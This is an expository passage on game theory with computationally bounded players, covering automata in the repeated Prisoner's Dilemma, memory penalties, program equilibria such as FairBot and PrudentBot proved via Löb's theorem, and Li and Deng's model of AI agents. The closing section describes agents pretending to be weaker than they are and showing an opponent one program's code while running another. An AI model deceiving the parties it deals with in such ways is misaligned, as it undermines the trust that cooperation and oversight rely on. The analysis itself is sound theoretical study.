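In these equilibria, the players choose their automata at random. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass explain that the players make random moves for a short time and then have to remember them. Twenty such moves have about a million possible sequences. An automaton needs a separate state for each sequence it must tell apart, and it can't also use those states to count rounds.

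Halpern and Pass doubt that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this kind of cooperation works by "exhausting" the machine and would collapse with any noise.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result in 1994. In their version, only the smaller automaton needs a size limit. Its size must grow with N, but more slowly than exponentially. Their theorem also covers other two-player games with rational payoffs, and any outcome of a single round that pays each player more than the opponent could hold that player down to.

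If both automata are exponentially large, defection returns. In a game of 100 rounds, an automaton with 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, can have a separate state for every possible history of the opponent's moves, so it can carry out any strategy, including one that counts the rounds.

### Penalties for memory

Ariel Rubinstein's *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986) puts no cap on the number of states in a player's machine. Each player picks the machine with the fewest states among those that maximise its average payoff. The game goes on forever, so there is no last round to undermine cooperation. Yet Rubinstein shows that cooperation can't be the outcome if each player's machine must be optimal at every stage.

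Suppose two copies of tit for tat cooperate in every round. Neither ever uses its defecting state, so a player who prefers smaller machines, even if only to break ties between equal payoffs, will save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates. The switch removes the threat of punishment that kept the other player cooperating, and that player now earns more by always defecting.

Halpern and Pass count memory differently and find that a penalty for using it can support cooperation. Their machines receive the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory, but counting the rounds does. They study a game of N rounds in which the payoff in round m is multiplied by δᵐ. With their payoffs, defecting against tit for tat in the last round gains 2 points, worth 2δᴺ after discounting. If the penalty for using memory is at least 2δᴺ, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and there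 are more than two rounds, then tit for tat is a best reply to itself. With δ at 0.9 and 50 rounds, a penalty of about 0.01 is enough.

They also suggest showing players how many rounds remain, as an experiment. If people then behave differently, remembering the round number probably took effort.

### A game without an equilibrium

Penalties can also leave a game with no equilibrium. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in Halpern and Pass's machine games, where players choose programs instead of moves. A player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game also deducts 1 if the player's program always makes the same move, and 2 if it randomises.

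No pair of programs is in equilibrium. Against any given opponent, the best fixed move earns at least as much as randomising and has a smaller deduction, so a player who randomises would do better by switching to that move. If both programs make fixed moves, at least one player would do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. The same argument works however small the extra deduction for randomising is.

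Removing the penalty for coin tosses doesn't solve the problem if computation time is still penalized. Suppose a program is penalized only for steps after the first 10,000. In the only equilibrium of the ordinary game, each player chooses each move with probability exactly 1/3. A program that always stops within T tosses gives each move a probability of m/2ᵀ for some whole number m, which is never 1/3. A program can achieve 1/3 by tossing a coin twice, assigning one move to each of three results and starting again on the fourth. But it may have to start again any number of times, so it sometimes runs past 10,000 steps and incurs a penalty that a fixed move avoids.

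In this case, the players can get very close to an equilibrium. If the program plays rock whenever 10,000 tosses haven't produced a choice, its probability of playing each move differs from 1/3 by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so an opponent can gain almost nothing by exploiting it.

Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if computation doesn't affect the payoffs, there are finitely many types and actions, and a program can calculate the payoffs and probabilities to any accuracy. John Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for players who can use any probabilities, but programs can only use computable ones. The equilibria are the solutions of a finite set of polynomial inequalities. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, if such inequalities have a solution in real numbers, they also have one in computable numbers. A program can then choose its move with those computable probabilities by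 generating random bits until they determine the move.

Equilibria also exist when computation lowers a player's payoff, provided that randomising does not lower it and the players choose from a finite list of deterministic programs. Each program then works like a single move whose payoff already includes the penalty for running it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Players who can read each other's programs can cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if both use a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, they will cooperate, and neither would gain by using another program. But adding a comment to one copy's code would make both defect. Barasz and colleagues designed programs that respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written.

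One of them, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for proof about the other, so one might expect both to defect. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. From their code, PA proves

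□A → B and □B → A.

If PA proves "A and B", it proves each part separately, so both programs cooperate. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B". Each program therefore finds the proof it searches for and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use proof systems that contradict each other, as long as both can prove everything provable in some shared system that is strong enough for this argument. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a related program that looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two copies of this program also cooperate with each other.

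FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

This test needs PA+1 because of how FairBot treats DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but if PA were inconsistent, it would also prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot rule out this possibility, as PA+1 can. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot, and against its own copies for the same reason. With PA+1, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the test about DefectBot. PA can prove that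 they pass, so Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation.

No fixed level of proof strength is enough for every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBots, which base their decisions on higher and higher levels of the hierarchy PA+n. If a program can be written as a formula of provability logic and defects against DefectBot, it will not cooperate with any WaitFairBot above some level.

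### Limits on proof length

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits FairBot's search to proofs of at most k characters so that the program can actually run. Two such FairBots cooperate with each other whenever k is above some threshold. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do if k were very large, they all either expected both searches to fail or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

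The proof uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let f(k) be a proof length that a program can calculate. Suppose the proof system proves, for every k:

If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

The system then also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that f(k) grows fast enough. Applying a general proof to a particular k means writing k down, which takes about log k characters. The system also has to prove that certain proofs exist, and doing this for a proof of length n takes a proof of length ℰ(n). So f(k) has to grow faster than ℰ applied to any constant multiple of log k. Critch expects ℰ(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) would only have to grow faster than log k. FairBot's limit is k, which grows much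 faster than that.

Programs with different code and different limits can also cooperate. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters shows that the opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The allowance G(ℓ) helps a program with a small k to reason about an opponent with a large k. If ℰ is proportional to proof length, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough, or 7 million characters for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate if both limits are above a threshold that depends on the pair.

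In this game, a tighter limit only makes the players worse off. If k is too small for the proof, both programs defect and earn 1 each instead of 3. The theorem doesn't give the threshold. Limiting proof length also doesn't make the search quick, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the bounded versions of their programs might take intractably long to run.

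### Equal and unequal players

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) use another kind of limit to model AI agents. Each player commits in advance to an infinite sequence of moves that eventually repeats a block of fixed length. The length of the block measures the player's computational power, and players receive their long-run average payoff per round. At first, Li and Deng require players to use their full power, so a player with power 5 must repeat a block of five moves.

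In one model, two players' powers grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. If the powers always differ after some point, every finite two-player game has sequences from which the most either player could gain by switching shrinks to zero as the powers grow. If the powers are equal, some games have no such sequences.

In matching pennies, a player gets 1 for winning a round and 0 for losing it. If both players repeat blocks of moves of the same length, one of them averages at most 1/2 per round. That player could average 1 by switching to a block that wins against every move in the other's block, a gain of at least 1/2.

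Now suppose the player who wants the coins to match repeats HT (heads, tails) and the other repeats HTT. Over six rounds, every move in one block meets every move in the other exactly once, so neither player can line up its moves with the opponent's, and each wins half the rounds. Either player can raise its average by at most 1/6, which the first player does by always showing tails. With blocks of 100 and 101 moves, this maximum gain can be as small as 0.005.

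Li and Deng relate this to the no-trade theorem in economics, by which rational agents with the same prior beliefs won't trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals that the deal is bad for the other side. They interpret an equilibrium as the absence of trade, and a failure to reach one as trade. On this reading, equal players may trade and slightly unequal ones don't. But nobody in their model exchanges anything, and their theorem is about whether strategies settle down. Showing that unsettled strategies lead to trade would require a model with goods and prices.

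In a second version, players can pretend to be weaker by repeating a shorter block than they could. Matching pennies then doesn't have even an approximate equilibrium, however powerful the players are, because one of them can always raise its average payoff by at least 1/3. The player with the longer block can switch to the other's length and win every round, which gains it more than 1/3 if it was averaging less than 2/3. Otherwise, its opponent was averaging at most 1/3 and can gain at least 1/3 by reversing every move.

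Li and Deng's proof of this result requires only that the stronger player be free to use the weaker player's block length. The proof involves no uncertainty or deception, although they attribute the result to the uncertainty that arises when players may hide their power.

Both failures also depend on limiting each player to a single sequence. If the players could fill their blocks by tossing coins, each would average 1/2 whatever the other did, and neither could gain by changing strategy. Neyman describes Elchanan Ben-Porath's similar theorem about automata that play matching pennies forever. A player with n states can protect itself by repeating a random block of n moves. A larger opponent gains a lasting advantage only if its number of states grows exponentially with n.

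### Does a limit have to be visible?

In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a limit of three states prevents a player from cooperating until the last round and then defecting, whether or not anyone knows about the limit. If the opponent knows, it also has a reason to cooperate. The table separates these effects by varying both the players' memory and their beliefs. We assume that a player expects tit for tat from an opponent it believes is limited, and constant defection from one it believes is unlimited.

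| Memory of both players | Belief about the opponent | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Three states | Limited | 12 |
| Three states | Unlimited | 4 |
| Unlimited | Limited | 10 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 |

Limited players who don't know about each other's limits do no better than unlimited ones. Unlimited players who wrongly believe each other to be limited cooperate for three rounds and then both defect. A player does best when it is unlimited and its limited opponent wrongly believes that the player is limited. The player then earns 13 against the opponent's tit for tat, and the opponent earns 9.

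A player therefore benefits if its opponent believes it is limited, but actually being limited loses it a point, so unlimited players have a reason to pretend. The opponent can't detect the pretense from their moves until the last round, when it can no longer respond, so it needs other evidence, such as the player's program.

The models of cooperation with limited memory avoid this difficulty by assuming that the limits are known. Halpern and Pass, for example, assume that all players know how much using each machine lowers a player's payoff. They find that cooperation can survive in a long game even if using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Both do better than they would if both always defected, but the second player does slightly better than the first. In Agent Simulates Predictor, too,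 the weaker agent gets the million only because the predictor knows how much computing power the agent has.

In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, a player has no reason to reveal a limit. The limit removes some of its strategies, which can't raise the payoff it can guarantee itself, and a much less limited opponent who knows about the limit may be able to exploit it.

FairBot, by contrast, cooperates because its code is visible. It doesn't need a limit, and two FairBots still cooperate when their proof limits are raised. A player with more computing power has difficulty only if its program is too complicated for the opponent to prove anything useful about it. But each player must also be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues assume that code is exchanged with perfect reliability, which they consider artificial. Without that assumption, a player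 could show its opponent FairBot's code and then run DefectBot.
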